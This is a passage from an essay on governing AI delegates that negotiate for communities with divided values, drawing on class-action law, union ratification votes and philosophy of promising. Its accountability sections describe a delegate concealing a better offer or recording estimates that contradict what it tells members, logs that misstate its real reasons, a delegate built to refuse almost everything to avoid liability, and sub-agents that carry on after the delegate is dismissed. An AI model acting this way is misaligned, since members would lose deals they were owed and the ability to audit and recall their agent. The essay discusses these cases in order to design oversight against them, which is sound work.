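The principle goes back to *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), which *The Story of Hansberry* (Tidmarsh, 2004) describes as the foundation of modern class actions. White homeowners in Chicago wanted to enforce an agreement that kept Black people from living in their neighbourhood. The agreement was valid only if 95% of owners had signed. About 54% had, according to Casebriefs' *Hansberry v. Lee*, but the court in an earlier class action had accepted that enough had signed, and the Illinois courts held that that decision bound the Hansberrys too. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because people who wanted to enforce the agreement couldn't represent people who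 wanted to resist it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) concerned a settlement for hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, whom asbestos had harmed or might harm later. The lawyers never intended to go to trial, and they filed the complaint and the finished settlement together. Open Casebook's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* explains that some members of the class were already ill while others had no symptoms, but neither group had its own lawyers. People who are ill want generous payments now, while people who may become ill want money kept for later. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the same people couldn't represent both groups.

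One reason to be stricter with class lawyers than with unions is that a union holds elections and has to keep working with its members after the deal. The members of a huge class may never have heard of the lawyers who settle for them.

If the nature community followed *Amchem* whenever its members disagreed, it could hardly have a group delegate. But it could use separate agents for the part of a negotiation where members' interests conflict. The 60 members who care only about forests and the 40 who care only about rivers all want the counterparty to pay for as much restoration as possible, so one delegate can bargain over the total. Each group should then have its own delegate for dividing that total.

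The offer of 3 is harder because there is nothing to divide. The 75 want the deal and the 25 want to stop it, which puts the 25 in much the same position as the Hansberrys. If the 25 have agreed to be bound by a majority vote, the community can still overrule them. But they should have their own advocate before the vote, because a delegate that has spent weeks negotiating the deal for the majority is unlikely to make the best case against it.

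### Which parts apply to a value community

Unlike the firemen in *Steele*, who couldn't choose another representative, members of a value community can leave and send their own delegate. This removes part of the argument for a special legal duty. The rest of the argument, that anyone with the power to act for others has a duty to use it for them, also applies to agents people choose.

Leaving may also achieve little. The 25 would still lose the forest if they quit and the others traded it away. The counterparty might refuse to talk to a second delegate, which would make the first one exclusive in practice. The delegate owes members more when it is harder for them to protect themselves by leaving.

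The three parts of the *Vaca* test translate fairly easily:

| Part of the test | A breach by the nature community's delegate | Something it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | It accepts 0.5, which is less than any member needs, for no good reason | It accepts 3, though another aggregation rule would refuse |
| Discriminatory | It ignores the 25 because they criticised the leaders | It follows a vote that the 25 lost |
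| In bad faith | It hides a better offer from the members | It keeps their exchange rates from the counterparty |

The limits on separate bargaining don't carry over as well. Congress wanted to prevent strikes and strengthen workers against employers, and neither aim gives a wilderness group a reason to silence its dissenters. The 25 should be free to campaign against a deal or approach the counterparty themselves. However, *J.I. Case* does suggest one useful rule for members who each own land. They could agree not to sell separately during the talks, since the counterparty could otherwise buy the parcels one by one at a much lower price. The rule should bind only members who accepted it, and should end with the talks.

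*Howard* is also a poor guide to what a delegate owes outsiders, such as loggers who would lose their jobs. It concerned racial discrimination by a union using powers Congress had given it. A private community has no such powers, so the loggers would need a different legal claim.

### What bad faith could mean for an AI

Bad faith usually involves a motive, such as a negotiator's hostility towards some members or hope of personal gain. The striking pilots accused their union of misrepresenting the negotiations to avoid a vote, and the Supreme Court left open whether the union had acted in bad faith. A court can infer a person's motives from what they said and stood to gain. An AI has no career to protect, and it is unclear whether it has motives in the sense that people do.

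Members could avoid this problem by defining bad faith by what the delegate does. It would act in bad faith if it gave members information that its own records contradicted, or pursued an aim that it concealed from them. For example, if it recorded an estimate that the counterparty would pay 4 but told members that 3 was the most they could get, they could show bad faith without knowing whether it meant any harm.

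A leader or developer who has captured the delegate may also have the motive, and the delegate could then serve that person's interests without lying. A standard that covered only the delegate's honesty would not address this, so it should also cover the people who instruct the delegate.

Discrimination may be easier to test in an AI than in a union official, who can't be put through the same negotiation twice. The community could run the delegate again on the same offer, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as which members had criticised the leaders. If its recommendation kept changing with this detail, members would have good evidence of unfair treatment. The test would still miss unfairness based on something that goes along with criticism, such as where the critics live, unless the community varied that too.

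### Whether an AI should get the same leeway

Some of the reasons for being lenient with unions also apply to an AI. A delegate has to balance the interests of members who want different things, and a judge has no better claim to know the right balance. If every disappointed member could overturn a deal, counterparties would stop making deals with the community.

Other reasons are weaker for an AI. The Department of Justice asked courts to consider a union's limits of "time, information, resources, and uncertainty". An AI can study thousands of pages overnight and compare many possible deals, so it has less excuse for overlooking a clause or making arithmetic errors. It will still be uncertain about what the counterparty or a court will do.

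A log of the delegate's reasoning could help members judge how it dealt with this uncertainty. Suppose the counterparty offers only 1.5 units of suffering prevented for each unit of wilderness, and a court may soon let it take the land without giving anything in return. The 40 need only 1 unit, so they gain from the deal whatever the court does. The 35 need 2, so they lose 0.5 if they accept and risk losing 2 if they refuse. They should accept if the chance of losing in court is above 25%. The 25 need 10, so they lose 8.5 if they accept and risk losing 10 if they refuse. They should accept only if the chance is above 85%.

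Suppose the delegate accepts, and the court then rules for the community in a similar case, making the deal look terrible. Under *O'Neill*, a judge would ask whether accepting was irrational at the time, and it probably wasn't. With a log, members can also check whether accepting made sense given the delegate's own estimate of the chance of losing. If it had estimated 40%, accepting was reasonable for 75 members. If it had estimated 10%, it should have known the deal was bad for 60 members, even though a more pessimistic negotiator might have had good reasons to accept.

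So the delegate should have wide leeway in how it balances members' values, but much less in whether it follows its mandate, uses the information it has and calculates correctly. Unions could reasonably object to being held to this stricter standard themselves, since their officials can't record every thought.

The reasons a model logs may not be what produced its decision. A developer who trains it to write logs that satisfy inspectors may make its explanations more convincing without improving its decisions. Rerunning the negotiation with different facts would help check whether the stated reasons affect the outcome.

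Even an accurate log can mislead people who read it after a deal has gone wrong. A delegate that considers hundreds of possibilities will almost always have recorded the one that happened. Members who find that entry may think the delegate should have acted on it, even if the delegate was right to treat the risk as small.

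## Which deals should members ratify, and how is the delegate held to account?

Members can read a log only after the delegate has acted. They can stop a bad deal before it takes effect by requiring that members ratify every deal. Ratification also changes the talks, because the other side knows it has to satisfy the members as well as their delegate.

### A deal has to pass twice

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described such negotiations as a two-level game, in which negotiators first reach a tentative agreement and then each take it home for approval. Neither home side can amend the agreement without reopening the talks, so each has to choose between this deal and no deal.

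Putnam defines a side's win-set as all the deals that would win this vote at home. The two sides can agree only if their win-sets overlap. If the nature community votes by simple majority, its win-set is every offer above 2 units of suffering prevented per unit of wilderness, because any such offer gets at least 75 of the 100 votes. If the counterparty can offer up to 6, any rate between 2 and 6 could pass on both sides.

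Members would therefore ratify a rate of 2.1 if the alternative were nothing, even if their delegate could have got 5, so a yes vote doesn't show that the delegate bargained well.

It may not even show that members got the deal they liked best. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of people want deal A and would rather have nothing than deal B. Another 45% want B and would rather have nothing than A. The remaining 10% prefer B but would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55% of the vote, so the negotiators decide which one the group gets.

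Leaders can use this power to get something they couldn't win at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate his country's economy. Putnam reports that Schmidt acted reluctant in public but privately favoured the policy, and let other governments push him into it. Similarly, a leader of the nature community who wanted a road through a forest could quietly encourage the counterparty to demand one.

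### When members are hard to please

The economist Thomas Schelling saw that demanding members can give their negotiator an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect the company to offer $1.60. They convince the members that the company can pay $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials then can't accept $1.60 even if they want to, and the company faces a strike that the officials can't prevent.

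This is like sending a delegate who is tougher than the members, except that the delegate can stay reasonable. It also doesn't need to bluff, because it can truthfully say that the members would vote the offer down.

Suppose the two sides settle halfway between the lowest rate the members would ratify and the highest the counterparty can pay. The table shows how the result depends on the share of votes needed to ratify a deal.

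| Votes needed | Lowest rate that could pass | Result if the counterparty can pay 14 | Result if it can pay 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 12 | No deal |

Raising the threshold to two-thirds changes nothing, because the same 75 members can still pass a deal alone. At 80%, a deal also needs votes from some of the other 25 members. This requirement gets a much better price from a rich counterparty but loses the deal with a poorer one. Schelling warned of this danger, that one side may commit itself to more than the other can concede.

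Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and the people at home reject it. A counterparty that has lost a deal this way may be wary of negotiating again. An AI delegate could reduce the risk by polling members before it agrees to anything, though members might exaggerate their demands.

Humphreys later points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a smaller win-set can rule out good deals as well as bad ones. But in his model, having to get a deal ratified usually helps the negotiator, even when those who must ratify it would prefer any likely deal to none. They can refuse a tolerable offer and wait for a better one. The exceptions are when the negotiators are very impatient and the thing at stake is hard to divide. A community trying to save a single canyon from a dam due next month may be close to such a case.

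A higher threshold can also make a group easier to satisfy. Bond and Eraslan (2005), in *Bargaining collectively*, consider a large group of creditors who can either close a struggling firm and collect $100 or accept a share of its future earnings. Nobody knows what the firm will earn, but each creditor has some private evidence. A majority vote combines this evidence well.

If the firm will earn either $100 or $200, it offers a majority-rule group half, and the creditors end up with $100 either way. Under unanimity, they would mistakenly reject half even when the firm was going to earn $200, so the firm has to offer more. If the firm will earn either $150 or $200, it offers a majority-rule group two-thirds, but a group that needs unanimity will accept less. Under unanimity, one creditor's vote changes the result only if everyone else votes yes, so a creditor with doubts may assume that the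 others have seen better evidence. Unanimity is therefore risky for a value community whose members disagree about facts, such as whether a forest is already dying.

The threshold also affects who gains within a group. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, model two groups dividing a fixed amount, each with its own ratification rule. A group that needs a larger majority gets more in total and shares it more equally. A group's size doesn't affect its total, though larger groups share less equally. If only some members can shape proposals, the group gets less and shares it less equally, because the excluded members expect little and accept worse terms.

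The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, an account of this research, explains the effect with the example of a treaty between Canada and the United States. If a simple majority of the Senate could ratify the treaty, Canada would need to please only 26 of the 50 states, but the US Constitution requires two-thirds, so Canada has to please 34.

The account also describes a 1944 treaty that gave the US more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and Mexico more from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied California's farmers. Much of the negotiation went through a Senate committee chaired by a Texan. The treaty still needed votes from 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could play the states off against each other.

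A counterparty could do something similar by sparing the mountains that 51 members love and taking the marshes that the other 49 love. A two-thirds rule would force it to spare some marshes too. The result applies less well to the offer of 3, which leaves members nothing to share out.

### The UPS contract that lost the vote

In 2018 the Teamsters union asked its members at the delivery company UPS to vote on a national contract. Members voted against it by 50,248 to 42,356, according to the Teamsters' *UPS and UPS Freight Contract Ratification Update* (2018), but it still took effect.

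Under the union's constitution, if fewer than half of the eligible members voted, rejecting a final offer took two-thirds of the votes. Only 44.3% of the 209,043 eligible members had voted, and about 54% of those who voted had voted no. On the same day, members at a sister company, UPS Freight, rejected their own contract by 4,255 to 2,601. Their turnout was 66.2%, so a simple majority was enough, and the union resumed talks with the company.

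The union said its constitution left it no choice about the larger contract. In Labor Notes' *Teamster Brass Overrule Member 'No' Vote at UPS*, a driver who observed the count argued that using the rule was a political choice, since the same leaders hadn't used it on the previous contract. The rule required negotiators to accept the final offer "or such additional provisions as can be negotiated", which seems to have left some room to seek better terms. Even UPS seems to have been surprised, since HuffPost reports that the company first issued a statement saying it was disappointed that members had rejected the deal.

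One argument for the rule is that it stops a small, angry group from deciding for everyone. Only 24% of eligible members voted against the contract. But even fewer, 20%, voted for it, and the rule counted members who didn't vote as helping the yes side.

Under the rule, voting yes could also help defeat the contract. Suppose another 12,000 members had voted, 7,000 in favour and 5,000 against. Turnout would have passed 50%, and the contract would have lost by 55,248 to 49,356. Some supporters therefore helped the contract by not voting. A value community that worries about low turnout would do better to extend the voting period or ask a random sample of members than to count not voting as consent.

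The leaders eventually faced consequences for overriding the vote. Bloomberg Law's *UPS Workers Have Easier Path to Tank Deal Under New Union Limits* (2023) describes how anger about the override helped Sean O'Brien become the union's president. In 2021, with O'Brien's support, the union changed its constitution so that a simple majority could reject a contract whatever the turnout. But this correction took three years, during which the workers were under the contract that most voters had rejected.

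### The Boeing machinists who refused twice

In 2024 about 33,000 machinists at the aircraft maker Boeing voted on three offers.

| Date of vote | Pay rise over four years | Union negotiators' advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 25% | Accept | 94.6% against |
| 23 October | 35% | None | 64% against |
| 4 November | 38% | Accept | 59% in favour |

*Boeing machinists vote to strike after 95% reject contract* (Koenig and Valdes, 2024) reports that the negotiators had unanimously backed the first offer. Jon Holden, the union's local president, recommended it because he couldn't guarantee that a strike would win more, though he predicted that members would vote to strike. A Boeing executive told workers that the company hadn't held anything back for a second vote. *Boeing workers reject new labor contract, extending strike* (North Platte Post, 2024) quotes the union as saying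 that its committee made no recommendation on the second offer.

*Boeing machinists strike finally ends as workers vote to accept contract* (Koenig, Wasson and Schoenbaum, 2024) reports that the strike lasted 53 days and that Boeing never agreed to restore the workers' old pension plan. According to the Daily Herald, over 26,000 workers voted on the final offer, a turnout of almost 80%.

At the average salary, a machinist lost about $11,000 in pay during the strike. But by Boeing's figures, average pay at the end of the contract would be about $13,000 a year higher than under the first offer. If the negotiators had been able to sign for everyone, the workers would probably have got only the 25% raise. Holden's advice was reasonable given what he knew, but members were still better off for being able to reject it.

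The votes fit Schelling's argument, but the effect of refusing is hard to separate from the effect of striking. Analysts estimated that the strike was costing Boeing about $50 million a day. Wilderness lovers can also vote no, but they often have no way to make a refusal that expensive for the other side.

People's World's *Machinists’ Boeing workers overwhelmingly reject pact, go on strike* (2024) explains that the first Boeing contract would have taken effect despite the members' rejection unless two-thirds had also voted to strike. Before a value community holds a ratification vote, it should decide what will happen if members reject the deal.

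Members can also lose a lot by refusing. Rivas (2025) reported in *Boeing strike in St. Louis ends after union approves new contract* that 3,200 Boeing workers around St. Louis turned down four offers in 2025 before 68% of them accepted a fifth. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing Union Accepts Contract Offer, Ending 102-Day Strike* (2025) put the final pay rise at 24% over five years. Boeing knew by then that these workers were willing to refuse, but they still had to strike for more than three months.

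### A thousand deals a year

These unions vote on a contract once every few years, but an AI delegate could make thousands of small deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining with suppliers, notes that automation lets firms negotiate contracts that would otherwise not be worth the effort. Both the gains and any systematic error then multiply across contracts.

Suppose the nature community has grown to 10,000 members, with the same mix of views, and its delegate makes 1,000 deals a year.

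| What members ratify | Average votes per member each year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every deal | 1,000 | Hardly anyone will read them all |
| The ten largest deals | 10 | Small deals can add up to a large loss |
| Limits set in advance | 1 | Some offers will be of a kind nobody foresaw |
| Every deal, through a random panel of 100 | 10 | Different panels may treat similar deals differently |

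Voting on every deal would take each member 83 hours a year at five minutes a deal. Most UPS workers didn't vote on a contract that set their own pay, so most members would be unlikely to vote on every deal, and the few with time to spare would end up running the community.

Voting only on large deals is more realistic, but the community has to define "large" carefully. If members vote only on deals above 100 acres, a counterparty that wants 990 acres can avoid a vote by proposing ten deals of 99 acres each. The delegate should therefore add up the acreage of all deals with the same counterparty, or over the same forest, when applying the limit. Acreage is also a poor measure of importance, because five acres of ancient trees may matter more than 500 acres of young pine.

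If members set limits in advance, they approve rules for deals rather than each deal. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the actions that such rules allow. In its example, an AI agent may change an employee's domestic flight if the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent asks about cases near the limit and must get approval for anything beyond it. The more serious the action, the more confident the agent must be that the rules allow it.

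The nature community could let its delegate trade ordinary land at a rate of 4 or more, up to 1% of the community's land each year. Armesto and Kolb warn that steps that are fine separately can be forbidden in combination. A company might let the same person draft some payments and approve others, but never do both for one payment. Similarly, ten deals could each take a harmless strip from the edge of a forest but together leave too little forest for its wolves. Their paper makes a proposal but doesn't test it, and members won't anticipate every offer when they set limits.

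A random panel of members can judge an unexpected offer without asking everyone. If a share p of members supports a deal and the panel has n people, the typical error in the panel's result is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 75% support and a panel of 100, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. About 95% of such panels will show support within 1.96 times that error, between 66.5% and 83.5%. The chance that a panel fails to show a majority is less than one in a million.

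A panel is much less reliable when members are closely divided. If 52% of members support a deal, about three panels in ten will have a majority against it. A sensible rule would be to hold a full vote whenever a panel's result is within 10 points of an even split. The 8.5-point figure assumes that everyone on the panel answers. If only 44 of the 100 reply, it grows to about 13 points, and those who reply may hold different views from those who don't.

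*Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations* (Cardona and Ponsatí, 2015) finds that most members of a group will prefer to give their representative full authority if they can choose the representative freely. Most prefer to keep a right to ratify deals only when the group's choices are limited or representatives are unreliable enough. Current AI agents look unreliable, judging by how often they broke their mandates in Liu's tests.

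For now, a community could let the delegate make routine, reversible deals within limits that members have approved, and send unusual ones to a panel. Every member should get a vote on any deal that is both large and irreversible. As the delegate's record improves, members could widen the limits.

### What a vote of 75 to 25 can hide

A vote counts how many members object but not how much they lose. Among the original 100 members, offers of 2.1 and 9.9 would both pass by 75 votes to 25. The first would leave each of the 25 opponents worse off by the equivalent of 7.9 units of suffering prevented per unit of wilderness, and the second by only 0.1.

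If a delegate reports only the result, these two deals look equally popular. Over a year, it could report a thousand approvals at 75% while the same quarter of the members lost heavily every time. Panels could also hide these losses, even if their percentages were accurate.

The ballot could also ask members how much better or worse the deal would make things by their own values. Opponents might exaggerate, so the community shouldn't let their answers decide the vote automatically, but it could use them to require the delegate to try to find a version of the deal that hurts the 25 less. The delegate should also report each group's total losses over the year.

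### Holding the delegate to account

The delegate's log should include the offers it refused and the ones it considered making, as well as the deals it put to a vote. Otherwise, members might ratify an offer of 3 without knowing that the delegate had turned down an offer of 5.

The delegate should also give members its reasons in writing before they vote, including who would lose from the deal and why it didn't hold out for more. That way, it can't adjust them later to fit how the deal turned out. The counterparty shouldn't see these reasons while talks continue.

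Few members will read a thousand logs, so somebody independent has to audit them. Suppose 20 of the year's 1,000 deals broke the mandate. An auditor who checked 100 deals at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. But if the only breach were a deal that gave away an ancient forest, the chance of finding it would be 10%. So the auditor should check every large deal and a random sample of the rest. The leaders alone shouldn't choose the auditor, and a minority of members, perhaps 10%, should be able to demand an extra audit.

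An audit achieves little unless members can act on it. The Teamsters had to wait for a convention and an election, but a community could withdraw an AI's authority within minutes. Withdrawal is harder if the delegate has created other agents to negotiate for it, because they might carry on after the community dismisses the delegate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, proposes recording in advance whether an agent may create others. Each new agent would carry a digital credential linked to the first agent's authority, so withdrawing that authority would stop them all. Counterparties could also check that the required approval for a deal was genuine.

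Members can't recover a forest by recalling the delegate that signed it away. For irreversible deals, the community could require a waiting period of perhaps 30 days between signing and taking effect, if the counterparty agrees. Some counterparties would want better terms in return for the delay.

Because an AI has no savings, someone else has to pay for the delegate's mistakes, whether or not a court gets involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* would give each group of agents a responsible person, but if that person were a volunteer at a wilderness charity, they might be unable to cover the cost of a lost forest. It seems fairest to charge whoever could most easily have prevented the error. The supplier would pay if the delegate broke a clear limit, and leaders would pay if they had secretly changed its instructions. Members would bear the loss from a deal that followed the mandate but turned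 out badly.

An insurer could cover the supplier and the leaders, and would have its own reason to insist on audits. But a supplier that pays compensation for bad deals and not for missed ones has an incentive to build a delegate that refuses almost everything. To counter this, the community could base part of the supplier's pay on how members rate the year's results, including the deals the delegate turned down. Money still can't replace a thousand-year-old forest, so the compensation the supplier could actually pay is a reasonable guide to how much the delegate should be able to give away without a vote.

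## Can a deal bind members who join later or change their minds?

Some deals have to last longer than most people stay in a group. If a random tenth of the nature community's members leave each year and new people replace them, the share of signers who remain after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six years, 48% after seven and 12% after twenty. So for about the last two-thirds of a twenty-year promise, most members would be people who never voted on it.

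Later changes in membership or opinion matter less when an exchange is already finished. If the community gave up a forest years ago, new members may regret it, but nobody is asking them to do anything. A promise not to sue or protest, by contrast, needs their cooperation.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* argues that one generation has no right to bind the next. Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it during their lifetimes. People's rights over land end when they die, and a generation has no more rights than the people in it. If a generation could pass on its debts, the land would belong to the dead, because they could already have spent what it will produce for centuries.

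To find the limit, he imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could commit themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people come of age and die every day, so he set the limit at the time when half the adults alive at the signing would have died. French mortality tables gave him 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19. He thought debts, laws and constitutions should lapse by then.

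By the same method, a community that loses a tenth of its members each year could make promises lasting up to about 6.6 years. If it lost a fifth each year, the limit would be about 3.1 years.

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law that expires is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". A value community has the same problem if the leaders who made a deal also decide when members may vote on ending it.

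### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in 1790 that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state. If they benefit from improvements made by earlier people, they owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invasion, also help people who aren't born yet, and 19 years might be too short to repay them. His test was that later people shouldn't owe more than they have received.

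Suppose a company prevents a large amount of suffering in one year, and in return the community promises to accept a dam for twenty years. Someone who joins in year 15 has to keep the promise but doesn't see the company do anything in return. They might still think the promise was worth making, since suffering matters whenever it occurs. But if the company spreads its side of the deal over the twenty years, later members can see it being carried out.

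Madison also asked how majority rule could bind anyone if newcomers had agreed to nothing. Either everyone would have to re-enact every law whenever somebody came of age, or each newcomer would have to expressly accept majority rule. He thought both were impractical, so he inferred consent from the absence of dissent.

A value community can show applicants its existing promises and have them accept these when they join, much as someone who buys a flat takes on the building's repair contract. Their consent is the best argument for holding later members to old deals. This argument is stronger for a club than for a country, because people are born into countries.

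The case for binding members to a deal is weaker if the community is the only group that companies will negotiate with. Someone who loves a canyon must then accept a dam there or have no say in anything else the companies negotiate. Acceptance also lasts only as long as membership, so a member who quits can protest the dam. The community can make lasting promises about its land, money and lawyers, but not about whether people will protest.

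Future members also have nobody to represent them at the talks, much like the people in *Amchem* who might fall ill later. Before it signs a deal, the community could appoint someone to argue for them.

### The Russian nobleman

People who stay can change too. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

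Years later he does ask, and says he releases her from her promise. The person who received a promise can usually release the one who made it, unless something like addiction is clouding their judgement. Parfit assumes that the husband's judgement is clear. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that this cynical middle-aged man can't speak for him.

Parfit thinks her view is easier to defend if a person's identity over time consists only of bodily and psychological continuity. Psychological connections can weaken, so a man may be only loosely connected to who he was at twenty.

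A delegate could end up in the wife's position if the members who set it up told it never to reopen a certain deal, and the members ten years later told it to reopen that deal. The founders could say, like the Russian, that a community without their ideals is no longer theirs.

However, this argument also works against the founders. Parfit finds it plausible that people who make promises can bind only their present selves, just as most of us think our commitments don't bind our children. If the later community really is a different group, the founders have less right to bind it.

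The delegate should therefore let current members change its instructions, but not a promise it made to a company, because the company relied on that promise and only the company can waive it.

Some Kantian critics of Parfit reply that people have practical reasons to set aside his theory of personal identity when they decide what to do. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail for individuals. But a community seems to have a strong practical reason to set the theory aside, since few companies would pay for a promise that lapsed whenever the community's members changed.

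### What a right to cancel costs

Suppose a company wants to dam a river and flood a canyon, and needs the community to promise not to challenge the dam's licence for 20 years. We measure amounts in the equivalent of units of suffering prevented, per unit of wilderness lost. The dam is worth 0.4 a year to the company and costs 2 to build. If the promise holds, the company can pay up to 20 × 0.4 − 2 = 6.

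Now suppose the community keeps a right to cancel, and the company thinks that each year after the first there is a 10% chance that members will cancel and close the dam. The dam's expected life falls from 20 years to about 8.8, so the company can pay only about 1.5. The median member still needs 2, because the canyon won't recover even if the dam closes early, so there is no deal. The deal would fail even if the members never meant to cancel, as long as the company thought they might.

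Madison expected the same to happen to property under Jefferson's plan. If people knew their rights might lapse on a certain date, those rights would lose value long before then.

The community could keep a right to cancel and agree to compensate the company for its losses if it used that right. With full compensation, the company could again offer up to 6. Later members would be free to change course, but they would have to pay the compensation.

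### Deals that work only while the outcome is unknown

A right to cancel does the most harm when a deal works like insurance, because anyone who turns out not to need the protection will want to leave. In a March 2026 Forethought essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse argues that some of the most valuable deals about a world with advanced AI work this way, so people must make them early or not at all.

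In the example where two great powers compete for 10,000 units of resources, the gain from a deal is the units left after each side gets just enough to make it as happy as fighting would.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

If the odds start out even, any news that favours one side shrinks the gain. Moorhouse shows that the gain also shrinks on average when the odds start out uneven. The side ahead may want to wait, but the other side can offer it a larger share for agreeing now.

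People can also make trades that depend on the answer to a moral question. Suppose Ava and Ben will each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is right. Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values them the same either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is wrong. His expected value rises from 50 to 50.4, and hers from 545 to about 1,040. An AI they both trust might judge whether the theory is right. Once it has ruled, one of them no longer has a reason to trade.

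Moorhouse's main worry is that people will sign before they are wise enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse suggests several guardrails:

- People would have to pass a test showing that they understood the deal.
- A court or an agreed AI model could void deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time, but not deals that merely turned out badly.
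- Nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raises a different objection, that powerful parties have often broken deals once they no longer needed them. Moorhouse also takes this problem seriously. One proposal is for the two powers to grow at the same pace, so that neither could win everything by cheating once. But a power might build the decisive technology in secret, and the AI systems that could enforce a deal are untested.

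For a value community, the cap looks like the most useful guardrail. Even founders who passed every test of understanding could not consent for people who join later, but a 10% cap would leave those people most of what there was to decide.

### An agent that rewards good forecasts

All of Moorhouse's deals are possible even when the parties agree about the odds. When they disagree, both can expect to gain from a bet, and an agent that serves both can settle it.

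In an example from Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split would give each a value of 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

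Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that a robot with fixed weights for Alice and Bob can't do as well as this for both of them. Harsanyi's theorem supports fixed weights, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. When people disagree, an efficient agent has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has since observed.

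Suppose Nora and Sam share a delegate that spends 100 units of money a year. Nora cares only about wilderness and thinks each replanted forest has an 80% chance of surviving. Sam cares only about suffering and thinks the chance is 40%. They start with equal weights, and each year the delegate learns whether one forest survived. Each survival doubles Nora's weight relative to Sam's, because she thought it twice as likely as he did, and each failure cuts her relative weight to a third, because she gave failure a 20% chance and he gave it 60%. If doubling the budget for a cause is always worth the same amount to its supporter, the efficient split of the money matches the weights.

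| What the delegate has seen | Spent on wilderness | Spent on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 |
| One forest survives | 67 | 33 |
| Three survive | 89 | 11 |
| Three survive, then one dies | 73 | 27 |
| Five survive | 97 | 3 |

Both have good reason to sign up. By their own forecasts, Nora values the second year's budget as much as a guaranteed 55 units for wilderness, and Sam values it as much as a guaranteed 54 for suffering. Fixed weights would give each cause 50.

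After five survivals, though, Sam might reasonably say that the delegate is no longer his agent, because being wrong about trees doesn't make suffering any less bad. The delegate could answer that it is doing what he agreed to. That is true, and it would be a good answer if he had understood the bet. It is a much worse answer to someone who joins in year six because she cares about suffering, since she made no forecast and yet only 3% of the budget goes to her cause.

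In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested how a losing principal would see such an agent. Their simulated agent moved across a grid towards one of two goals. One principal believed every move would work, and the other believed a fifth of moves would slip. In one run, the agent headed for the second principal's goal but turned towards the other goal after eight moves in a row had worked. Until then, the second principal would still have expected a good result. In another run, the first move slipped. The first principal had been certain this couldn't happen, so their weight fell to zero at once.

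Desai and colleagues say that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell note that the gains depend on people upholding the contract after it has settled their bets. A community could limit how much anyone loses by guaranteeing each cause at least, say, a third of the budget. This would reduce the expected gain, but Sam would have less reason to leave.

The result also assumes that people know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. If Nora is a forester who has watched a hundred replantings, Sam should probably revise his forecast before anyone bets on it. Critch adds that people may misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and that efficiency doesn't guarantee fairness. For example, an agent that served Alice and ignored Bob would also be efficient.

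### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Nora and Sam both preferred the shifting weights when they started, and unanimous preference is usually a strong reason to adopt a plan. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that agreement shouldn't settle the matter if people have different reasons for it, which he calls spurious unanimity.

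Suppose a company offers to replant a bare hillside. Nora votes yes because she expects a wild forest. Sam votes yes because he expects the saplings to die and leave a hillside with few animals to suffer. One of them will be disappointed. The shifting weights appeal to them in the same way, since Nora expects the trees to live and increase her influence, while Sam expects them to die and increase his.

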